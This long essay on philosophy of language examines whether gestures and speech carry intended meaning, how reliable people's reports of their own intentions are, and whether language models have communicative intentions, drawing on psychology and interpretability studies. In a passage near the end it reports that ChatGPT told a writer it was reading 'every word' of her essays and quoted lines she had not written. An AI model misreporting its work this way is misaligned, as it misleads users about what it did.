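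In an earlier study, Levelt had people describe the same kind of picture to a tape recorder. They sometimes left out a direction when it was the same as the one before, as in "then a blue one, then a green one" when going along a row, but never when the path turned.

In the new experiment, 13 people gestured throughout and 13 made few or no visible gestures. (The other four mostly used their heads.) Two of the constant gesturers regularly left the directions to their hands, and a third did so some of the time. One description ran "it goes to a black one, to an orange one, to a blue one", with no directions in it at all, and would have been hopeless over the telephone. The remaining ten gesturers seemed to give complete descriptions in words. Melinger and Levelt compared these ten with the 13 who hardly gestured:

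| Average number of directions left out | Gesturers (10) | Non-gesturers (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Path kept the same direction | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Path turned | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 4.8 | 0.9 |

With so few people, the difference in the totals fell short of the usual standard for ruling out chance (p = .08). The difference in the second row is more impressive. The non-gesturers always mentioned the turns, as did the people in Levelt's earlier study. The gesturers left out turns about as often as they left out repeated directions, but only when their hands were showing the turn.

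People who leave things out may also happen to gesture a lot, so Melinger and Levelt checked whether the gestures came before the omissions by looking at descriptions that began with an overview of the whole picture. Speakers left out at least one direction in 17% of descriptions with no overview, 34% of those that began with an overview in words, 70% of those that began with one in words and gesture together, and 95% of those that began with one in gesture alone. Overviews given in the middle or at the end had no such effect, so speakers seem to have left out directions because they had already shown them. However, the figure for gesture alone comes from only 20 descriptions, and the statistical tests treated descriptions as independent even when the same person gave several.

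Of all the experiments described here, this one comes nearest to showing that speakers intend their gestures to inform. A speaker who has to convey a direction and shows it only with her hand seems to be using the gesture to convey it. However, making the gesture might simply give her the feeling of having dealt with the direction, so that she moves on without saying it. She would then leave out the same things whether or not anyone was watching. But Melinger and Levelt report that, in a similar study, speakers whose partners couldn't see them also gestured but did not make these omissions. This favours the view that speakers rely on their gestures to inform, although a comparison within one experiment would be more convincing, since people who can't be seen also gesture differently.

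The experiment provides less support for *tacit* intentions. The instructions stressed that speakers could use any means they liked, including their hands, which probably drew attention to their gestures. Most of the overviews given in gesture alone followed a phrase like "The figure looks like this", so they were foreground gestures by Cooperrider's criteria, and the speakers must have known they were making them. The ten people who sometimes used only gesture for a whole turn are a more interesting case, but the experiment did not measure whether they realised they were doing it.

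### Wilson's argument from prediction

Wilson concludes that people do intend their gestures to communicate. He thinks that Wharton and others have denied this only because they assume that intentions require awareness. On his account, people in conversation constantly make predictions at several levels. A speaker predicts how her listener will take what she says, and also which words, sounds and movements she is about to produce. As long as the listener reacts as expected, she doesn't need to attend to the lower levels. She is likely to become aware of them only when something goes wrong, for example when he looks puzzled and she has to rephrase.

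Gesture improves these predictions because it presents the message in a second form. Wilson compares it to a code used in mobile phones, which sends each message twice, once directly and once scrambled, so that the receiver can recover the original even if both copies contain errors. He therefore objects to theories that treat a gesture repeating the words as wasted effort, since a speaker who wants to be understood has a good reason to convey the same thing in two different ways.

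The argument explains why gestures are useful, but a movement can be useful without being intended. Wilson mentions that people understand speech better when they can see the speaker's lips, yet speakers move their lips to make sounds, and hardly anyone intends the sight of them to inform people. To distinguish gestures from lip movements, Wilson relies on evidence that people design their gestures for particular listeners. They turn their gestures towards the space they share with the listener, and make them larger and more complex when they think somebody is learning from them.

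Jennifer Gerwing and Bavelas found a more specific adjustment. They had people play with toys and then describe the same toy to two others, one who had also handled it and one who hadn't. Raters compared videos of the two descriptions. For 19 of the 20 speakers, they judged the gestures made to the person who hadn't handled the toy to be more informative, complex or precise, and the other speaker was a tie. Wilson calls evidence of this sort "insurmountable" for the view that gestures are mere by-products of speaking.

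It is too strong to say that speakers intend every gesture they adapt to a listener. Speakers also shorten a word when they repeat it in a conversation, and it would be odd to say that they usually intend to. Still, a speaker can't adjust her gestures to what a particular person knows about a toy unless her beliefs about that person somehow influence her hands. This influence is part of what would make a tacit intention her own. The adjustment also rules out the idea that gestures just follow the speaker's mental picture of the toy, since that picture would have been the same for both listeners.

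Wilson's argument works less well for the woman giving directions. On his view, she needn't be aware of her hand any more than of her tongue, because both are means of getting her message across. But "left" was part of the message, and if she had been keeping track of the message as a whole, she should have known that she had already conveyed it. His comparison with the phone code doesn't help, because it depends on the message being sent twice. The woman conveyed "left" only once, with her hand, and the man would have missed it if he had been looking at the bakery. Wilson could reply that predictions about meaning can also be unconscious. That may well be right, but it goes beyond his claim that attending to the higher levels makes people unaware of the lower ones.

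### What someone who requires awareness can say

McGinn and Schiffer could accept all of these results. Nobody disputed that gestures inform listeners, and they can attribute the adjustments to habit or to an unconscious sensitivity to other people. They can also agree that Melinger and Levelt's speakers intended many of their gestures, because those speakers may well have known what they were doing. Cooperrider's distinction fits their view, since they can say that speakers mean things by foreground gestures but that background gestures only reveal information without the speaker meaning anything by them.

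The evidence is limited because none of these experiments measured both whether speakers relied on their gestures and whether they were aware of them. The best evidence that speakers rely on their gestures comes from people whom the experimenters had encouraged to use their hands. The clearest cases of unnoticed or pointless gesturing, such as gesturing while on the telephone, come from speakers who had no good reason to rely on it.

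An experimenter could add a question about awareness to the test in which the listener sometimes looks away. Soon after a speaker's hand has shown a turn, the experimenter would interrupt and ask whether she has told the listener which way to go. If speakers often answered "not yet", and others who were allowed to continue said the direction aloud only when the listener had looked away, it would be very hard to deny that people can rely on gestures they don't know they have made. Schiffer could still deny that these speakers *mean* something by their gestures, but he would need a better reason than the absurdity of meaning something without knowing it, because the speakers would be doing nearly everything else that people do when they mean something.

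The evidence so far is compatible with the view that communicative intention requires awareness, but gives it little support. The experiments on toys and visible listeners suggest that a speaker's knowledge of her audience can shape her gestures in detail, and she probably doesn't have to notice each gesture for this to happen. But people also gesture on the telephone, where the listener can't see them, so a gesture that fits what the speaker is saying isn't necessarily part of the message.

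### Tone of voice and facial expression

Wharton has a more detailed account of unplanned signals than McGinn or Schiffer. Working with Deirdre Wilson, he compared shivering with smiling. Shivering can show an onlooker that someone is cold, but its function is to warm the body, so it is only a sign. Smiling is a signal because its function is to convey how a person feels, even when it is involuntary. Tone of voice includes both. A tremor in a frightened speaker's voice is more like a shiver, and the warm tone people use with friends is more like a smile.

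Neither a shiver nor a spontaneous smile needs a communicative intention, but a person can add one by deliberately letting others see it. A shivering guest can stand where her host will notice and perhaps close the window. People can also roughly imitate these signs, by rubbing their arms and saying "brrr" or by smiling when they aren't pleased. Wharton thinks that most co-speech gestures are natural signs, like the shiver, and that speakers can deliberately show them even if they didn't produce them intentionally. This explains how an unplanned movement can become part of what somebody means. Tone of voice can work the same way: a speaker who notices that she sounds annoyed and decides to let the other person hear it is then communicating her annoyance.

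Hand gestures fit this scheme less well than voices and faces do. A smile means roughly the same thing whoever is smiling, and evolution could have given it that function. Evolution can't have linked a sweep of the hand to the way to a particular station, so the gesture's content has to come from what the speaker was thinking or trying to do at the time. That makes a gesture a better candidate than a smile for being intended. But if the speaker never notices the gesture, it has to count as intended without being shown in Wharton's sense, because she can't decide to let a movement stand if she doesn't know she made it.

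## What people can report about what they meant and why they said it

The experiment proposed above for unnoticed gestures would end by asking the speaker whether she has told the listener which way to go. Much of the dispute about awareness depends on how far to trust her answer. Schiffer relied on what speakers can say about their own meaning, while Unnsteinsson thought they could be wrong about it. Psychologists have tested people's accounts of themselves for half a century and found many mistakes, but few about what someone meant.

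### Content, reason and process

A self-explanation is a speaker's own account of why she said something (language models produce them too). Suppose a man spends the morning mopping up under a leaking sink. At work that afternoon he tells a colleague, "Your plan won't hold water." She could ask him about three things:

- The content he meant, which is that her plan has a flaw in it.
- His reason for telling her, which is that he wants her to fix it before a meeting.
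- The process that produced those words. The sink had put water in his mind, so "won't hold water" came to him before "won't work".

If a man criticizes a colleague's plan and she asks why he put it that way, he may say that it's just an expression he uses a lot. He would be wrong about what led him to choose those words, since he normally says "won't work", but he would still be right that he meant her plan was flawed. He could also be wrong about his reason for criticizing it, for example if he mainly wanted to impress their boss, who was listening.

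Transparency is a thesis about content and intentions, and the answer to Anscombe's question "Why?" is a reason. Hardly anyone in the dispute claims that speakers can observe the process that produces their speech, and Levelt and McGinn both said that much of it is unconscious. So evidence that people are mistaken about the process doesn't undermine either side, unless they are also mistaken about the content.

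### Ocean, moon and Tide

The best-known evidence against self-explanations comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and behaviour. In the study closest to ordinary speech, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence their answers in a later task. For example, learning "ocean–moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight cues of this kind raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%.

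The experimenters then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the words had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these students had noticed the effect. For each cue, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number the cue had actually influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some cues nobody reported the influence, and for others far more students reported it than the cue could have affected.

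A student who said "Tide" meant Tide, and knew it. The mistake was about how the answer came to mind, and it may have been smaller than it looks. About half the students who gave the expected answer would have given it without the cue, so "My mother uses Tide" may have been a full explanation for some of them. For others it may have been part of the explanation, since "ocean–moon" can hardly bring Tide to mind for someone who has never come across the brand. The figures show that some students left out a cause, but they don't show which students did, or that the causes students mentioned were false.

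Two of Nisbett and Wilson's other studies are harder to explain in this way. In one, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. In the other, 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, but some read a version without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to how moved they were, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect.

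Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own reactions as an onlooker would, by picking out a plausible cause. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will give the right explanation, but so would anyone else who heard about it. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a person's report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows the general situation.

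The woman giving directions would fail this test if she saw a film of herself and said, "I must have been showing him where to turn." She might well be right, but any bystander could have said the same. Speakers do much better at reporting what they meant. Unnsteinsson's man with the fishing rod knows which bank he means, while an onlooker would guess the wrong one. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have this kind of advantage over observers in knowing their own sensations, emotions and plans. They suggested that people overestimate their insight into mental processes partly because they confuse it with this private knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson therefore grant much of what Schiffer needs, even though theirs is the classic paper against introspection.

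Critics thought that Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far even about processes. Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes they said people can't report, which makes it easy to reclassify any correct report as a report of something else. The critics also found that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests, and when they reanalysed one study, they found clear signs that people did have some access to their mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson warned that they had mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so nobody can use their results to estimate how often people are wrong in daily life. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people had been no better than their subjects' reports. They also cited research in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say, with at least some accuracy, which facts had weighed most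 in their judgments. They attributed this accuracy to rules learned in training.

### The man who went for a Coke

A confabulation is an account that sounds sincere but that the speaker has made up to fit the circumstances, without drawing on the process it describes. Unnsteinsson quotes Carruthers's description of a striking case in which a patient confabulated an intention. Surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. Only the left half could produce speech, though the right half could understand some words. Experimenters flashed the instruction "Walk!" to the right half only, and the man got up and began to leave the testing van. When they asked where he was going, he said, "I'm going to get a Coke from the house."

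He was clearly wrong about why he had stood up, but he may have been right about what he intended when he answered. Once he was standing, he may have decided to get a Coke, much as Grice's philosopher decides how to interpret his own obscure passage. In that case he had the intention he reported and was wrong only in thinking that it had made him get up. His answer was also an act of communication. He meant that he was going to get a Coke, and nobody doubts that he knew he meant this. The same is true of everyone who confabulates aloud, because a person can't offer a false explanation of her behaviour without meaning something by it.

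The case is also very unusual. The half of the brain that answered the question had never received the instruction, so it was poorly placed to explain the action. Most people's brains have no such gap, so the case doesn't show how often most people make up intentions. But it does undermine one argument for transparency. According to Unnsteinsson, such patients insist that they know what they intend even after being reminded what the surgery can do. If a made-up intention can feel this certain, people's certainty about their intentions is weak evidence that they are right.

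### Choice blindness

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group had left something out of its explanations, but not that a particular person had. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that nobody was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's research, and offered their own method for doing so. They had introduced this method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), where they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes handed them the photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but three times he used a card trick to give them the one they had rejected.

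Participants pointed out only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they mentioned in an interview afterwards. Many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Some of these reasons could only apply to the rejected face, such as when participants who had chosen a blonde praised the woman's dark hair. Independent raters found the explanations after a swap just as detailed, emotional and confident as those given when there was no swap. A few participants gave reasons that fitted only their real choice, for instance by saying that they liked a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn, so they still remembered some of their original reasons.

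People may have noticed the swap and been too polite to say so. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Digest* that the interviews afterwards ruled this out, but later research makes that look doubtful. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerised version with 32 people in Singapore, who mentioned only 16.9% of the swaps at the time. Once the experimenters had asked whether there had been any problems, 75% of the participants had reported at least one.

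Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested the objection more thoroughly. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a screen, swapped the chosen picture eight times, and measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards they looked through all the pairs and picked out the ones they thought had involved a swap. Counting both the immediate and later reports, they detected 92% of the swaps, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures, including the ones they had said nothing about. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Nine of them said later that they had taken the swaps to be part of it, and eight admitted to making up reasons for liking a picture they hadn't chosen, so those eight were playing along rather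 than confabulating.

The result was weaker in a second experiment, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white faces like those in the original study. Participants could later identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported at the time. Even identifying a swap later doesn't prove that a participant noticed it when it happened, since she might look at the pair again and realize that she would never have chosen that picture. A card trick is also more convincing than a computer, because people know that computers go wrong but don't expect a photograph to change as it is passed across a table. So some of Johansson and colleagues' participants were probably fooled, but fewer than the original figures suggest.

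People who miss a change can still remember their own opinions. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how much they liked the look of 20 faces, then altered three of the ratings by three points out of ten. Participants missed about 41% of the alterations. But when the experimenters revealed the trick and asked for the original ratings, participants gave the altered one only 3% of the time. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people can also confidently reject the face they wanted if they reached it by a wrong movement. Participants seem to have judged what they had chosen partly by how their hand had moved.

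These mistakes are about what people chose and why. If people can invent a reason for a choice they made a few seconds ago, they can presumably invent one for a remark too. That is a problem for anyone who takes the answer to Anscombe's "Why?" at face value. But someone who wrongly says "I chose her for her dark hair" still knows what she means by that sentence.

### Hearing oneself say a different word

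*Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment on what happens when people say one thing and hear themselves say another. On Levelt's model, a speaker compares what she says with the message she set out to express, so she should notice the mismatch at once. Lind and colleagues suspected that speakers often have no such detailed message and listen to themselves partly to find out what they have said.

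The experiment used the Stroop task, in which people see colour names written in coloured letters and must name the colour of the letters. Someone who sees the word "green" in grey letters should say "grey". The 78 participants, all Swedish speakers, did this for 250 words while hearing their own voice through sound-blocking headphones. The experimenters secretly recorded them saying *grå* (grey) and *grön* (green). Four times during the task, as a participant said one of these words, a computer blocked the sound of her voice and played her recording of the other. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

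When the recording was well timed, to within about a fiftieth of a second, participants detected 32% of the exchanges, and most of those who did had only a vague suspicion. When the timing was worse, they detected 55.5%. Including both kinds of timing, there were 91 undetected exchanges. Here is what participants did after them, taking the case where someone said "grey" and heard "green":

| Response | Number | Share |
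|---|---|---|
| Answered "green" | 35 | 38.5% |
| Corrected themselves, e.g. "I mean grey" | 15 | 16.5% |
| Answered "grey", but said later that they were correcting a mistake | 27 | 29.7% |
| Answered "grey", and it was unclear what they believed | 14 | 15.4% |

Lind and colleagues added up the first three rows and concluded that people believed they had said the inserted word in 85% of these cases. When no word had been exchanged, people answered the question correctly 99.4% of the time.

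This result is startling, but it concerns which word people *said*. In the second and third rows, 42 responses came from people who thought they had said the wrong word and still knew the right one. A speaker who said "I mean grey" correctly reported what she had meant to say, though she was wrong about what she had actually said. Even the people who answered "green" may have known that they had intended to say "grey", but they were asked only about what they had said, and they relied on what they heard. Naming colours for a computer is also a poor example of communication, because there was nobody in the room to tell anything to.

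Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) argue more broadly in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* that people often haven't fully settled what they are about to say, and work out the details by listening to themselves and watching how others respond. They favor Dennett's suggestion that several possible remarks compete in the speaker's mind until one wins. This may be true of much conversation, and it would be a problem for Levelt. But a speaker who hadn't settled exactly what she meant before she spoke isn't mistaken about her intention, because there was no exact meaning for her to get wrong.

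### How far the voice experiment can be trusted

Critics of the experiment recalculated the detection rate without Lind and colleagues' exclusions and arrived at 73%. The difference comes mainly from trials after a participant had first caught an exchange. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) reply in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* that participants would be listening for tricks from then on, so their later trials are weak evidence about ordinary speech. This is a fair reason to leave those trials out, and counting only the first exchange each person heard avoids the problem. Whichever side is right about the later trials, participants detected only 38% of first exchanges, even though half of those were badly timed.

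The critics also argued that the headphones didn't reproduce how people normally hear themselves, which is partly through the bones of the skull. Perhaps any voice saying "green" at that moment would have confused people. Lind and colleagues largely accept this. On their theory, speakers may use any voice they hear as evidence of what they said, if it is plausible in the circumstances.

Research with strangers' voices suggests limits to what people will accept as their own speech. In *Perceiving a Stranger's Voice as Being One's Own*, Zheng, MacDonald and colleagues (2011) found that people who heard a stranger's voice in time with their own speech took it for a modified version of their own voice. The illusion broke down when the voice no longer matched what they were saying. In a similar experiment, *Rubber voice illusion exposed neural correlates of voice perception and vocal adaptation*,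 half the participants felt at least slightly that a well-matched stranger's voice was theirs or under their control, but the average rating was close to neutral. Lind and colleagues' participants accepted a word they hadn't said, probably because it was in their own voice, sounded similar to the right word, and was the mistake that the task invites. The experimenters agree that nobody asked to name a picture of a cat would be fooled by hearing their own voice say "mat".

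The two sides disagree about whether the Stroop task makes detection harder or easier. The critics think resisting the written word uses attention that people would otherwise give to monitoring their speech. Lind and colleagues answer that monitoring is unusually easy in this task, because every answer is either right or wrong and people have just seen the right one on the screen. Both points are reasonable, and Lind and colleagues admit they don't know how far the result applies to everyday talk.

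### Mistakes about what one meant

The voice experiment is the most useful of these studies for the case of the woman on the street corner. It weakens the earlier argument that she didn't mean "left" because, if asked whether she had told the man which way to turn, she would say not yet. That answer would be a report of what she had done so far. If people can be wrong about which word they said a second ago while knowing what they meant to say, she could be wrong about whether she has already shown him the way. Her answer is still some evidence about her intention, because the people in the experiment knew what they had been trying to say, whereas she wouldn't report having tried to show him anything with her hand.

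Unnsteinsson needs examples of people who were wrong about the content they meant, and none of these studies provides a clear one. The students who said "Tide" were wrong about what caused their answer, Johansson and colleagues' participants were wrong about what they had chosen and why, and Lind and colleagues' participants were wrong about which word they had said. The split-brain patient comes closest, since he reported an intention that hadn't produced his action, but it was an intention to go somewhere rather than to communicate something, and he may really have had it by the time he reported it. Schiffer can accept all of this evidence and still hold that speakers know what they mean.

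A direct test would need to fix the content beforehand, as Melinger and Levelt did with their coloured circles. An experimenter could give a speaker something to convey and an ambiguous sentence to convey it with, have the listener take the sentence the other way, and immediately ask the speaker what she had meant. If many healthy people sincerely gave the listener's interpretation, too soon to have forgotten their own, that would be strong evidence against transparency. For now, the best examples of speakers who are wrong about what they meant are imaginary, like Conn and his remark about the Poles.

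## Whether language models have communicative intentions

In most of the cases so far, someone clearly meant something, and the dispute was about how much they meant. The woman on the street corner intended to direct the man to the station, even if she didn't intend her hand to tell him "left". Suppose he asks a chatbot on his phone instead, it answers "Turn left at the bakery," and he finds the station just as easily. The chatbot's answer contains the word "left", but it is unclear whether anything in the chatbot intended him to learn which way to turn.

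### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model is an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the model takes in the text so far and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each token starts out as a list of numbers, called a vector, which passes through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens. Engineers first train the network to predict the next token in an enormous collection of writing. They then turn it into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies.

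### The denial of communicative intent

The best-known denial comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. *Text generated by an LM is not grounded in communicative intent* quotes their claim that a language model's text has no basis in communicative intent, in a model of the world, or in a model of the reader's state of mind. They thought chatbots seem to communicate because readers automatically imagine a person behind any text and work out what that person must have meant. Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean, since nothing in its training connects words with things.

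Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, sets out the argument about intent like this:

1. Genuine linguistic competence requires communicative intentions.
2. Language models lack communicative intentions.
3. Therefore, language models lack linguistic competence.

Leighton rejects the first premise and accepts the second, but warns that people often draw much broader conclusions from the second. A system could lack Grice's nested intentions but still have ordinary goals, and even without goals it could produce text that is about something. Human intentions may also be involved. If someone has a chatbot draft an email and then sends it, the email conveys what the sender intends, whatever went on in the chatbot.

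In *Do language models lack communicative intentions?* (2025), the philosopher Nuhu Osman Attah disputes the second premise. He argues that people who deny intentions to models rely on strong Gricean assumptions about language, and that research on humans has shown these assumptions to be false. Without them, he sees no good reason to think that models lack communicative intentions. The study Moore cites gives him some support, because children of 10 and 11 couldn't reliably follow thoughts as complicated as Grice's analysis seems to require. Children that age still communicate, so a model's failure to follow such thoughts wouldn't show that it lacks communicative intentions.

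This removes one argument against models having communicative intentions without showing that they have them. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie probably has no nested intentions. But she is addressing somebody, and if her father hands her a carrot, she will try again. Anyone who credits a model with a simpler kind of communicative intention needs comparable evidence.

The philosopher Justin Tiehen gives a different argument that language models lack communicative intentions. In his view, speech acts such as asserting and promising require communicative intentions, these require an understanding of other minds, and that requires an understanding of causes, which he thinks models can't acquire. Attah's objection applies to the first step. The results on whether models understand other minds are mixed. According to Millière and Buckner, the best models have matched people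 on standard tests of reasoning about beliefs, but researchers have also made models fail by changing the tests in trivial ways.

### Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that most human intentions are implicit, so they can't be accused of setting a standard that humans fail. Their argument is simple:

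1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had the right intentions, which may be implicit.
2. Language models can't have intentions of the right kind.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models are meaningless.

They support the first premise with examples of ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she means that kind of bat. Even so, most people would judge what she said to be false. Her intention seems to have settled which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners reasonably understood her differently.

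Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. When Sita says there is a bat in the window, she implicitly intends to communicate that there is a flying mammal there if her thought that there is one explains why she says the sentence. She doesn't have to tell herself which sense of "bat" she means, or be able to report the intention.

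That is much less than Grice required, and it doesn't mention an audience. The woman on the corner meets the condition because her thought that the station is to the left explains why her hand went left. So do Galen Strawson's involuntary speakers, who say their thoughts aloud without addressing anyone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a speaker needs some belief, perhaps also implicit, about how others will interpret her. But the intention itself is only a link between a thought and what it leads her to say. Such a link also falls short of a communicative intention as Sperber and Wilson understood it, and it should be easier to find in a machine.

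### Whether words need an intention to have a meaning

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that very little intention is needed for a word to refer to something. In an example Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy, who had never heard of Peano before, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so when Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano. She can refer to him because she got his name from people who use it for him, and Mandelkern and Linzen think a model picks up names from its training text in the same way.

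Saul Kripke, who developed this view of names, thought an intention was still necessary. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor, because she doesn't intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be "pretty lightweight", amounting to a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They admit they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they see no clear argument against it either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention to speak English wouldn't determine which kind of bat Sita meant.

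Whoever is right about names, referring to something isn't the same as communicating. Someone who mutters "Peano proved it" in her sleep may well refer to Peano without telling anybody anything.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that words need any intention to be meaningful, citing slips of the tongue as evidence. A quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She has said something false and will lose the point. She never intended to use the word "rats", yet it kept its ordinary meaning. Stone and Stojnić think the meaning depends on which word the speaker's language system selected and how that word came down to her from earlier speakers. This also explains Sita's case, because her language system selected the word for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account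 does worse with the quiz contestant, because it implies that her thought about cats made her sentence true.

Stone and Stojnić also point out that people can't criticise chatbots for saying false things unless the chatbots' words mean something. They describe how the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines she hadn't written. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that she was only pretending, perhaps without noticing, that a competent speaker had produced the text. They call the result ersatz meaning, and compare it to reading a sentence into an ant's trail that happens to form letters. But ChatGPT's words, unlike the ant's trail, are connected with English through its training on what English speakers have written.

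Stone and Stojnić have the stronger argument, so the chatbot's "left" probably means left. But they leave open whether a chatbot itself means anything by its words, and they doubt that current chatbots have communicative intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise could therefore be true even if their first is false.

### Whether "bat" gets the same vector in every sentence

Several of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for the second premise are checkable claims about how models work. The most specific is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. If so, nothing inside the model could do what Sita's thought does for her.

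The claim is true of the vector a token starts with. It isn't true of the later layers, because attention changes the vector according to the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić explain how this comes about with the word "racket". A model predicts better if it expects words like "serve" after one kind of racket and words like "din" after the other, so training gradually pushes the vectors for the two uses apart. They cite two studies as strong evidence that trained models do distinguish fine-grained senses of words. A chatbot that has been writing about caves will therefore have a different internal state at "bat" from one that has been writing about cricket. (If "A bat is stuck in the window" opens the conversation, the word "bat" has almost no earlier text to draw on, but a human listener couldn't tell which kind it was either.)

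Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the same claim about whole sentences, and *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon 2026) tests a very similar claim. Kwon wrote 120 messages in which someone shares a thing they have made, in pairs with identical endings such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one message of each pair, the sender first said, for example, how proud they were, and in the other they first asked for blunt criticism. Kwon then trained a probe, a simple program that predicts a piece of information from a model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a text). The probe used the activations from just before the model replied to predict which kind of reply the sender wanted.

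Kwon tested the probe on phrasings it hadn't seen in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, the probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6 and every time at layer 24. A program that looked only at which words the messages contained was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The probe also succeeded in five other models. It could not have succeeded if a sentence had the same encoding regardless of context.

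Hattiangadi and Schoubye's fallback argument is that any set of vectors could be interpreted in infinitely many ways. That is correct, but the same is true of patterns of firing neurons in Sita's brain. One of her concepts is presumably a concept of flying mammals because of some connection between her and the animals, whether direct or through other people. If the objection is that models lack this connection, it is Bender and Koller's argument, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye present as separate from their own.

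They also object that tokens often divide words in arbitrary places, so a model loses the information about which units have meaning. Stone and Stojnić reply that human listeners face a similar problem, since "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it." A model can recover words from a sequence of tokens, as people do from a continuous stream of sound.

### What training on prediction shows

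Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that, because engineers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, any implicit intention a model has would be the intention to predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy, because it treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

Researchers trained a model only to predict the next move in lists of moves from the board game Othello. Although they never showed it a board, they could read off from its activations which squares held which pieces. When they altered the activations to flip a piece, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. Later work suggested that the model relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one coherent picture of the game. Still, training it to predict moves had produced internal states that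 track the board and guide its output. By the same reasoning, training a chatbot to predict text doesn't prevent it from developing internal states about, for example, streets and stations.

Stone and Stojnić's own case against communicative intentions has a similar weakness. They point out that engineers train chatbots to score well on a reward model, a program that estimates how much people would like a reply. The program rates text, so nothing guarantees a higher score for conveying any particular fact. They add that an intention, as Bratman understands it, commits an agent to a course of action and restricts what she considers next, whereas a system that only looks for the highest score has no such commitment. But the reward model is used in training and normally plays no part when the finished chatbot replies to someone. Whether the chatbot settles on something and sticks to it depends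 on the trained network, and researchers have found at least one case in which it does.

### Planning a rhyme

The case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued the poem with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the team had expected the model to write the second line word by word without much forethought. It could then have looked for a rhyme when it reached the end.

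At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit", two words that would rhyme. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes the model as choosing the rhyme first and then building the rest of the line to lead up to it.

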